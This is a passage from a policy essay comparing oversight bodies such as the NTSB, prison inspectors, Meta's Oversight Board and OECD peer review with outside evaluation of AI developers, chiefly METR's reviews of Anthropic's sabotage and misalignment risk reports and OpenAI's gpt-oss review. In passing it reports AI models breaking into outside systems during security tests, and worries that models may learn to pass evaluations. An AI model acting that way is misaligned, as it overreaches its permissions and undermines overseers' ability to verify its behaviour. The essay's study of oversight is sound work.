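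A rapporteur does not need a government's consent to send it a letter describing an allegation and asking for a response. The rapporteur later publishes the letter with any reply. In a study for the Brookings Institution, Ted Piccone found that governments left many letters unanswered and that only a minority of letters led to any step towards dealing with the complaint. A reply is weak evidence of change, since a government can simply deny the allegation.

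Philip Alston, then rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, visited the Philippines in February 2007, and the visit is often counted as a success. Gunmen had been killing left-wing activists, and the army blamed the deaths on purges within the communist movement. Alston came at the government's invitation, interviewed witnesses and officials, and said publicly that the army was in denial about its role. Killings of activists fell by more than half that year, according to local human rights monitors. The Philippine Supreme Court created a new remedy for people under threat, and the US Congress attached human rights conditions to part of its military aid to the country.

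It is hard to say how much of this was due to Alston. Killings had peaked in 2006, so some decline was likely in any case, and the government had set up its own commission of inquiry before he arrived. But his report gave judges and American legislators an authoritative account to act on, and they could impose consequences that he could not. Even so, when Alston followed up two years later, the courts had not convicted any soldier of the killings he had investigated.

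Rapporteurs had much less success with the American detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. In 2005 the US government offered some of them a short visit but would not let them speak to detainees in private, so they refused to go. In February 2006 five UN experts published a report based on other evidence, including interviews with former detainees, and called for the camp to close. The government dismissed their findings partly on the ground that they had not accepted its invitation.

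A government that restricts access can thus make a critic choose between a visit that reveals little and a report that is easy to dismiss. The rapporteurs were probably right to decline a supervised tour, because it would have let the government claim that outsiders had inspected the camp. In 2023, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin became the first rapporteur to visit Guantánamo and meet detainees. She described continuing cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The government disputed much of her account, and the camp stayed open.

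Researchers have better measurements for a related part of the UN system, the expert committees that rule on individuals' complaints under human rights treaties. Their rulings are not legally binding. *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner 2023) studied complaints against repressive governments before the Human Rights Committee, which has received more than 3,000 petitions since 1966. Governments reduced the most severe abuses, those involving bodily harm, soon after the committee ruled against them. They did not do so when a victim merely filed a complaint, or when the committee found no violation.

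The gains were short-lived and came mainly from cases in which a civil society group represented the victim. Schoner thinks these groups matter because they publicise the ruling at home. The committee publishes its view on average four years after receiving a complaint, so by then someone has to revive public interest in the case. People can complain to the committee only if their government has agreed to allow it, which excludes some of the least cooperative governments.

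### What METR has seen inside Anthropic

Like a rapporteur on a country visit, METR relies on an invitation. The nonprofit has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the dangers of its models several times, with varying access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted versions of the report, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a later sabotage report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

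In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that a summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and crude to show much about the risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

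Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

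METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. METR made minor wording changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

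Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement is therefore much less reassuring for future models, which will be more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

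The public version of the risk report left out examples that affected METR's judgement. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A grader working only from Anthropic's published documents would therefore have rated the monitoring too generously, with no way of knowing it.

Outside access can also lead a company to examine its own records more thoroughly. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. In August, staff who were assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to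 about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

This is fairly strong evidence that access made a difference. Anthropic had already announced its results and had little to gain from revealing that its search was incomplete. It might have found the missing transcripts eventually without METR, but it found them in August because it was preparing transcripts for an outsider. METR had not yet published anything about them.

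### More access and more redactions

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplied them with company equipment and office space. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that under the new terms Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. Anthropic can still require the team to remove some sensitive information.

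METR published two documents on 5 November after a review with much deeper access. Anthropic had provided data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

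In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish that second judgment.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its spring report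 on four developers, METR had said that redacted information was not important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

One difference between the private and public versions did become visible. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate but sounded more certain than the estimate justified.

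Redactions weaken the second premise of the argument for publicity, which is that people believe a finding and can compare it with others. Anyone who doubts METR's estimate must either trust METR's judgement or ignore the estimate. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, objects to this reliance on judgement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is still young, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Outsiders who could see the evidence might find mistakes that a handful of reviewers had missed.

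Deeper access does not solve this problem of method. An inspector general who obtains an invoice knows what it should look like, but an evaluator who obtains a model's test results may be unable to tell whether the model behaves well or has learned to pass the tests. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the new arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

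### Access that a company can take back

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. A financial auditor with comparable ties might have to withdraw.

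The threat of losing access could influence even an honest reviewer. Suppose METR believed that a blunt report would raise the chance of losing access from 5% to 20%. It might then soften the report because it sincerely thought it could do more good by keeping access. An outsider could not tell whether the report was mild for this reason or because the evidence was mild. Government testers face the same pressure, since Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on goodwill and has already lost access once.

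METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because it published serious criticism of Anthropic even when the company held a veto. But METR also accepted the company's central conclusion about catastrophic risk in its reviews of both the February and August reports, so Anthropic never had to choose between tolerating a reviewer and continuing its work. It will face that choice when a reviewer concludes that the risk is high and that Anthropic should stop something valuable.

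The public would be worse off if companies refused outside reviewers altogether, because monitors would have to rely on what the companies chose to publish. The better replies to Gyges are attempts to make access harder to withdraw.

Contracts can do part of this. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that terms varied widely between companies. OpenAI let evaluators publish freely about a model once it was public, but required prior approval for work done before release. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers and wrote up their results internally. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said that evaluators could publish without its approval after a release. A stronger contract would run for a fixed period and require the company to announce any early termination and give its reasons, so that cutting off a reviewer would draw public attention.

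Evaluators can also refuse weak terms, as the rapporteurs did over Guantánamo. An evaluator should publish its minimum terms before negotiating, because otherwise the company can portray a refusal as a disagreement over details. But any contract expires, and the company can then decline to renew it and say that it has found a better evaluator.

Using several reviewers makes this harder. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and that it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. If one reviewer lost access after a harsh report, the others could say so. Two reviewers who see the same evidence can also check each other's reading of it.

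But Anthropic chooses all the reviewers, so it could gradually give more work to those who are easier to deal with, without dismissing anyone. Letting an outside body assign the reviewers would largely remove this option. Long, non-renewable terms would too, because a reviewer who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the company.

The remaining reply is to make access a legal duty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already moves toward this. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to give independent evaluators adequate time, information and access, including to the versions of a model with the fewest safety restrictions. The code makes exceptions when the company has shown that a model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or when it cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The company also chooses the evaluator,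 so the code creates an expectation that someone will look but gives no particular monitor the right to do so.

A law modelled on the Inspector General Act could go further by naming the monitor, entitling it to a company's records and stopping the company from choosing the monitor's successor. The experience of inspectors general suggests that such a law should also specify what happens when the company disputes the meaning of "all records", and should give the monitor stronger protection against dismissal than a notice period.

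A legal right of access could also reduce the harm done by redactions. Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's report because other developers might use it. That reason would not apply to a legislative committee that could keep the evidence secret. Inspectors general can already report to Congress on matters that the public cannot see. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read METR's full report. A subpoena would deliver the evidence once, to people with the power to impose consequences on Anthropic for what it showed, but it would not oblige Anthropic to give METR access again.

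## Making the target answer: recommendations, deadlines and follow-up

A developer can give an evaluator access, allow it to publish and then ignore what it wrote. Some oversight bodies that can only publish rely on a duty to answer, which makes it harder for the target to stay silent. The target can refuse a recommendation, but it must say publicly, by a fixed date, what it will do about each one and why.

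A target with a duty to comply must do what it is told or risk a penalty, while a target with a duty to answer only has to reply. Suppose a factory receives a recommendation to install guardrails and must reply within 90 days. It can meet that duty in full by writing that it won't install them because the machine already stops when anyone opens the gate. If a regulator had ordered the guardrails, the factory would have to install them.

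A duty to answer can make an audience more likely to act, though it gives the audience no new power over the target. Legislators do not have to find out whether the company did anything, because they have its dated reply. A written refusal is also awkward to explain after an accident. And the reply may show the monitor that it misunderstood something.

### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents and serious rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It can subpoena evidence but cannot write safety rules or fine anyone. Investigators go to the site, collect wreckage and records, and interview witnesses. The manufacturer, the operator and the regulator usually help establish the facts, since they know the equipment best, but the NTSB does the analysis without them. Its board members then vote on the probable cause and recommendations.

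Federal law gives the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, 90 days to answer each National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommendation in writing. The department must say whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give detailed reasons for any refusal. Manufacturers and airlines have no such legal duty, but the NTSB makes it public when they have not replied.

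Every recommendation has a public status, which the NTSB assigns. These are the main ones, from the NTSB's *Status Explanation*:

| Status | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | Automatically, when it issues the recommendation |
| Open, acceptable response | The target plans to do what the NTSB asked |
| Open, unacceptable response | The target disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB still hopes to change its mind |
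| Closed, acceptable action | The target has finished the work |
| Closed, reconsidered | The target refused, and the NTSB accepts its reasons |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The target disagrees, and the NTSB sees no point in further argument |
| Closed, no response received | The target never replied |

A recommendation therefore stays open if the target has only promised to act, and it is labelled "acceptable action" only when the work is finished. The "reconsidered" status also gives the target a reason to argue honestly, because a good argument can clear its record.

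The response to a seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, shows the system working. In September 2022 a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter dived into the water, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. Investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, which let a nut unscrew in flight. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual to make the ring a single-use part, clarified the assembly instructions and warned operators about unapproved seals. In April 2026 the NTSB closed the three recommendations behind these changes, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The changes may well save lives, but they were cheap because the manufacturer did not have to ground or redesign the aircraft.

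The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. In 2025 it issued 131, and it closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, a success rate of 88% among those 76 closures. Recommendations usually take several years to close, so most of the 67 probably date from earlier years, and 67 out of 131 is not a valid success rate.

An older series, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*, runs from 80.5% in 1988 to 82.2% in 2008 and never moves by more than half a point from one year to the next. This steadiness suggests that the figures are cumulative rates since 1967, in which a bad year would barely show. If the NTSB had closed 10,000 recommendations with an 82% acceptance rate, and targets then accepted only half of the next 400, the cumulative rate would still be 80.8%.

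One refusal had deadly consequences. In 1999 the Miss Majestic, a wartime amphibious truck converted to carry tourists, sank in an Arkansas lake. Its canopy trapped passengers, and 13 people died. In 2002 the NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard require these "duck boats" to have enough built-in buoyancy to stay afloat when flooded. It also recommended that, until boats met this standard, the Coast Guard require operators to remove any canopy that could block an escape. The Coast Guard imposed neither requirement. In July 2018 a similar boat sank in a storm near Branson, Missouri, killing 17 of the 31 people on board. Congress ordered new safety rules in December 2022.

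The NTSB's record gave Congress a remedy that experts had already worked out and showed clearly who had rejected it. But it took a second disaster to make Congress act, and even then Congress took more than four years. It is also easy to read too much into this case, because people remember the refusals that preceded a disaster and forget those that did no harm.

### The 28-day letter

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Prisons inspects jails in England and Wales, usually without warning, but it cannot close a prison or dismiss a governor. Since 2017 the chief inspector has been able to send the Justice Secretary an "urgent notification" about a prison in serious trouble. The minister must reply within 28 days, and both letters are published (HM Inspectorate of Prisons, 2017). The reply must explain how conditions will improve immediately and in the longer term.

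This duty rests on an agreement with the Ministry of Justice. A bill would have written the deadline into law, as Russell Webster describes, but it fell when the government called the 2017 election. Ministers have nevertheless taken the deadline seriously:

- Inspectors left Pentonville prison on 10 July 2025, and Taylor (2025), in *Urgent Notification*, invoked the process six days later.
- The chief inspector sent a notification about Woodhill prison on 19 March 2026. Lammy (2026), in *Urgent Notification*, dated the reply 15 April, and the government published it with an action plan the next day, exactly 28 days after the notification.
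- Three inspectorates issued a joint notification about Oakhill, a secure centre for children, on 31 July 2025. The minister published a response on 28 August, again on the last permitted day.

A deadline can evidently produce a reply and a plan, but the plan may not work. HMP Woodhill received its first urgent notification in 2023, and Oakhill Secure Training Centre received its first in 2021. Both have since received another, as recorded on the government's pages *Second Urgent Notification for HMP Woodhill* (2026) and *Second urgent notification for Oakhill Secure Training Centre* (2025). Any gains from the first action plans were therefore not enough or did not last. However, these are two of the worst cases, and a fair assessment would require knowing what share of all notified institutions got into trouble again.

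After an urgent notification, HM Inspectorate of Prisons goes back to carry out an "independent review of progress", in which inspectors judge how far the prison has dealt with each concern. The review is much better evidence than the minister's letter, because the people who found the problem look at it again.

Such checks showed that prisons had, for the first time, left more of the inspectorate's recommendations unachieved than they had fully achieved, as Peter Clarke, then chief inspector, noted in the 2016–17 annual report. The inspectorate later replaced its long lists of recommendations with a smaller number of concerns, leaving managers to find the remedy. That change makes sense, but completion rates from before and after it are not comparable.

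The decision rule helps explain why a minister might reply on time and then achieve little. Relieving overcrowding or recruiting experienced officers costs far more than sending a letter, and few voters will punish a government for the state of its prisons.

### Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest precedent for AI, because its target is a large technology company that voluntarily accepted a duty to answer. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as it was required to do. The recommendation was not binding, and two months later Meta publicly declined to suspend the accounts, saying that a suspension would not be consistent with its policies.

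The Oversight Board made 317 recommendations to Meta between 2021 and early 2025. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) groups together the 74% that Meta has implemented, has in progress or "reports as work it already does". Some recommendations led to visible changes, such as labels on images and video that AI has created or altered, though Meta also had other reasons to introduce labels, including pressure from governments.

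The three parts of that 74% mean very different things. A recommendation changed nothing if Meta was already doing the work, and Meta may still finish, scale back or drop work that is in progress.

Meta publishes its own status list, and the edition for the second half of 2025 shows how much depends on the middle category. It covers 89 recommendations:

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 24% |
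| In progress | 49 | 55% |
| Long term | 17 | 19% |
| No further updates | 2 | 2% |

The success rate is 79% if work in progress counts and 24% if only completed work does. Both rates cover only part of Meta's record, since the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta presumably drops finished items from later lists, which would make 24% too low as a lifetime figure.

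In its detailed tracking, the board separates recommendations that Meta has shown it carried out, using published information, from those that Meta only says it carried out. The headline figure combines the two.

The Real Facebook Oversight Board, an activist group, has argued since 2020 that the official board lets Meta look accountable while the company keeps the important decisions for itself. Events in January 2025 supported that view. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later objected that Meta had announced the changes hastily. Meta could make these changes without refusing any recommendation, so they did not affect the 74% figure. In December 2025 Dawn reported that the board admitted to frustrations after five years, although it also said it had won more transparency and more respect for free expression.

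### Why acceptance rates mislead

Like an inspector general, any oversight body can raise its acceptance rate by asking for less. This need not be cynical. Staff learn which recommendations the target accepts, and drafting one it will probably reject feels like a waste of time. Over the years the recommendations become more modest, so the acceptance rate rises while the body achieves less.

Success rates also depend on how recommendations are categorized. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations from its list of priorities. Targets had met or exceeded six, including one by an alternative route, and had failed to carry out one. The NTSB closed the eighth, a railway recommendation from 2004, because it had issued a newer one to replace it. The success rate is 75% if the replaced recommendation is counted and 86% if it is excluded. But the replacement was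 still open, so the target had not completed the work 15 years after the original request.

A better measure would give credit for important changes that someone has verified and that the target would probably not have made anyway. One way to write it is

score = Σ (*w* × *v* × (1 − *b*))

where *w* is the importance of a recommendation, *v* is 1 if the body has verified the change by a fixed date and 0 if it has not, and *b* is the estimated chance that the target would have made the change without being asked.

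Suppose a cautious body makes ten minor recommendations, each with *w* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, and verifies nine of the resulting changes. A bolder body makes five of the same minor recommendations and five major ones, each with *w* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. It verifies all five minor changes but only one major one.

| | Acceptance rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious body | 90% | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 |
| Bolder body | 60% | (5 × 0.2) + (1 × 10 × 0.9) = 10 |

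The bolder body has achieved more than five times as much, despite a much lower acceptance rate. The weights are a matter of judgement and *b* is a guess, so the score is only as reliable as those estimates. The body should at least record the estimates before the target replies. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever the target accepted was important.

Even a verified change can fail to reduce the harm it was meant to address. A prison may carry out every recommendation on violence and still become more violent. Where the harm can be measured, as injuries and plane crashes can, an oversight body should report that figure next to its tally of recommendations.

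### Have AI developers promised to answer?

No frontier developer appears to have made a standing public promise to answer each recommendation from an outside reviewer in writing by a set date. Meta's promise to its Oversight Board concerns posts on its social networks. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can do that without publishing a reply to them.

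Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, comes fairly close to making the company answer its reviewers. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly unredacted risk report if the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer then publishes its disagreements and recommendations for reducing risk. Anthropic asks the reviewer to finish within 30 days but sets no deadline for its own response. It expects to "invest some time in answering follow-up questions", which helps the reviewer but does not tell the public which recommendations the company has accepted.

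Anthropic has sometimes responded to reviews by changing the document. In May 2026 METR published its original review of the February risk report and an updated version of that review. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed, and committed to publishing a further review if the revision materially affected its opinions.

Legislators have had a formal reply too. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the evidence it had redacted from METR's study of how far AI was accelerating the company's research. White (2026) replied a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report, repeating Anthropic's earlier reason for the redactions,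 and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The letter has merits as an answer because it is prompt and public, gives a reason, and acknowledges a drawback. But it does not explain why the committee could not read the evidence in confidence. Under a stronger duty to answer, Byrne could return the reply as incomplete, much as the NTSB can mark a response unacceptable and keep the recommendation open.

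### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

OpenAI went further in 2025 while preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone could download and train further, including for harmful purposes. OpenAI therefore trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see whether they would reach the "High" capability level in its safety framework. It asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before release.

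The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported in the system card that it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had called highly urgent. It described what it had done and explained why it refused the other three urgent ones. For example, one reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find errors in laboratory procedures, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping the test would leave a major gap. This refusal is useful because readers can weigh the reason for it.

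In a later account of its outside testing, OpenAI said it had given its reasons when it did not adopt a recommendation. But the system card explains only three of these refusals, so the public has no explanation for the other eight. METR did receive reasons for the refusals of its own proposals.

Seventeen of the 22 recommendations came from METR, which then checked what OpenAI had done. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but the table in METR (2025) adds up to eight. The difference probably comes from a request for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached the "High" level, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR judged only partially addressed. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not reveal them.

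That disagreement concerns perhaps the most important item on the list, because a company can move a threshold that outsiders cannot see. A company that assesses its own work will tend to resolve doubtful cases in its own favour, as OpenAI seems to have done here. METR's follow-up revealed the disagreement.

Some of the changes improved the tests. OpenAI added laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes to the training data and built a new troubleshooting test that the model could not have seen before. It also reported separately how often the model failed because it refused to answer, since those refusals would otherwise have looked like a lack of knowledge.

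But OpenAI had limited what the reviewers could ask for, so they did not have to learn to keep their requests modest. Recommendations had to concern the tests or ways of drawing out the model's dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. A recommendation to postpone the release for six months would not have been allowed, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to one.

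Publicity also played a smaller part than it does at the NTSB. The reviewers sent their recommendations privately, and OpenAI made most of the changes before the public knew about them. METR published its account in October 2025, more than two months after the release, and needed OpenAI's approval to do so. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper at the company's request, but says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI may have cooperated partly because it expected its answers to appear in the system card, but it had also asked for the advice and could use it.

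### A public list of open recommendations

METR's table covers a single exercise. No AI monitor appears to keep a continuing public register, like the NTSB's, of which recommendations each developer has accepted, refused or ignored.

The Future of Life Institute made 30 recommendations to nine companies in its summer 2026 index. The index's summary lists each company's recent progress beside the new recommendations, without marking earlier ones as open or closed. Five companies answered the institute's survey, but the survey covers their practices, and a company can complete it without responding to any recommendation.

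Some of the 30 recommendations would suit a register well. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI will either do or not do. Other recommendations would be almost impossible to mark as closed. The institute wants Anthropic to "treat prevention as seriously as interpretability/detection", and the two could argue indefinitely about whether it had.

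The institute would not need anyone's permission to start. It could send each company its recommendations, allow 28 days for a reply, then publish the replies and name the companies that sent none. Companies would probably describe much of their work as "in progress", so the institute would have to judge the status of each recommendation itself and ask for evidence before closing it. To check changes inside a company, such as tighter monitoring of its own models, the institute would need help from someone with access.

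The timetable would also have to be much faster than the NTSB's. An aircraft may fly for decades, so a recommendation that takes three years to close can still prevent a crash. But a developer may replace a model within months, and a recommendation about its safeguards could be out of date before the company answers it. A monitor could require each reply before the company's next major release, while the recommendation can still affect the decision to release.

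## Pressure from equals: OECD peer review

Accident investigators and prison inspectors are outsiders to the organisations they criticise, but examiners in a peer review know they will be reviewed themselves. The best-known peer review covers foreign bribery, in which a company pays an official in another country, usually to win a contract or a licence. Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign group, has called this review the "gold standard" of monitoring. If it works poorly, weaker peer reviews probably do too.

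The United States made foreign bribery a crime in 1977. Many European governments tolerated it, and some gave tax relief on the bribes. American companies complained that they were losing business, and in 1988 Congress told the president to negotiate with other countries. The resulting OECD Anti-Bribery Convention took effect in 1999, and its members promise to punish their own companies for bribing officials abroad. Members check on one another rather than relying on a court to enforce the promise, and officials from the 46 members meet in Paris four times a year to do so, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*.

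The members have a reason to be strict with each other. A government that stops its own companies from bribing may cause them to lose contracts, and it gets little in return unless other governments do the same.

### How a review works

The Working Group started with the wording of laws and moved gradually towards what governments do with them. The OECD (2024) describes four phases:

- Phase 1 checks whether a country's law meets the convention's standard.
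- Phase 2 looks at whether the country has the institutions to apply that law.
- Phase 3, which began in 2010, concentrates on enforcement and on weaknesses left over from Phase 2.
- Phase 4, which began in 2016, continues this work but adapts each review to the country's particular problems.

In its guide to Phase 4, the OECD (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. Two member countries act as lead examiners. Each normally sends two experts, and at least one of them should work in law enforcement.
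2. The country under review answers a standard questionnaire and extra questions written for it.
3. The examiners and OECD staff visit for two to four days. They meet prosecutors, judges, companies and campaigners. Government officials may sit in on the meetings with outsiders but should not intervene.
4. OECD staff draft a report with the examiners. The country can comment, and the whole group then debates the draft.
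5. The group adopts the report by "consensus minus one". The reviewed country can have its objections recorded but cannot block the report.
6. The OECD publishes the report with a press release. Within two months the country must publish the summary and recommendations in a national language.
7. Within two years the country must answer every recommendation in writing and give reasons where it has done nothing. The group then decides which recommendations the country has implemented fully, partly or not at all.

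This gives the Working Group most of what the NTSB has, including a requirement that the country under review respond and a public verdict that the country does not write itself. The Working Group has less access to information than an inspector general, because a country can withhold anything its own laws protect.

If a country still falls short, the group can repeat the whole evaluation. It can also write to ministers, send a delegation to meet them, issue a critical public statement or suspend the country's progress to the next phase. The measure closest to a financial penalty is a "due diligence warning", a public notice that businesses may need to look more carefully at companies from that country. Banks and customers might act on the warning, though the group cannot make them do so.

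### Pressure on delegates, less on governments

In a 2015 survey of delegates and OECD staff, 76.1% said that the Working Group exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, but only 51.4% said the same about public pressure. About nine in ten of the delegates who answered felt pressure to carry out the recommendations their country had received.

The survey measured perceptions, and only 74 of the 192 people approached took part. Delegates who spend several weeks a year in these meetings may also want to believe that they matter. But 17 interviews, conducted between 2014 and 2020, suggested that the pressure was real. Delegates described tense and sometimes aggressive sessions. They dreaded a repeat evaluation, which takes officials in several ministries from their normal work, and the threat of one had led some countries to make at least minimal reforms.

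Many of the people who had to carry out the reforms did not attend the peer review meetings. A justice ministry that sends delegates to Paris may be embarrassed by criticism that the finance ministry barely notices. One delegate told the government at home about a negative report and got little reaction. Several delegates said that bribery abroad was a low priority because voters did not feel its effects.

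Countries often reformed only after a scandal. Germany became much more active after investigators uncovered bribery at Siemens, the engineering company. The peer review was still useful then, because it had already identified the gaps in the law and reformers could cite it against reluctant colleagues.

The Working Group has tried to increase the pressure. Galindo-Romero's *No Shame While Naming and Shaming* (2019) drew on more than 40 interviews and an analysis of the group's reports and press releases. It found that the group's tone had become harsher but its reach remained limited. The design of a peer review also seems to matter. A comparison of five peer reviews among states found that institutional factors and participants' acceptance of pressure best explained how much pressure each review exerted, while the policy area did not explain the differences, according to FASoS's *Open access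 article published in 'Cooperation and Conflict'*. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use peer review in a new field.

The enforcement record is much less impressive than the survey. About two decades after the convention took effect, 21 of its 44 members had never concluded a foreign bribery case. By the end of 2024, 16 of 46 had still not reported any conviction or sanction, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). The two counts use slightly different definitions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Members had together convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies in criminal proceedings since 1999, but the number of additional people sanctioned each year had fallen from roughly 30 before 2022 to about 22 afterwards.

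Some members with no cases may have few companies that operate abroad, and the figures do not show how many bribes were paid. Even so, it is hard to believe that no company from any of the 16 countries paid a bribe in 25 years.

Peers also have little influence over a powerful member that has changed its position. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the US foreign bribery law, arguing that it harmed American competitiveness. At the Working Group's March meeting, other members expressed concern and invited the United States to report back in June, according to the OECD (2025). Two former chairs of the group joined in a letter of protest to the US attorney general, according to the International Bar Association's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines. But the president's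 order had itself called for new guidelines, so the timing is poor evidence that the peers' criticism had much effect.

### How Britain came to pass its Bribery Act

The Working Group's clearest success, a new British bribery law, took about a decade. Britain joined the convention at the start, but its bribery statutes dated from 1889 to 1916 and made it very hard to convict a large company. In 1998 the government's law reform advisers recommended replacing them. The Working Group also repeatedly asked for a new law, but an attempt at one in 2003 failed.

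In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company. The government said that continuing would endanger national security. The Working Group responded by ordering a repeat evaluation, and its examiners returned to London in 2008. Their report that October criticised Britain's continued failure to reform and warned that foreign business partners and development banks might start scrutinising British companies more closely.

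Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. A company now commits an offence if someone working for it pays a bribe and it lacked adequate procedures to prevent this. The fine has no upper limit.

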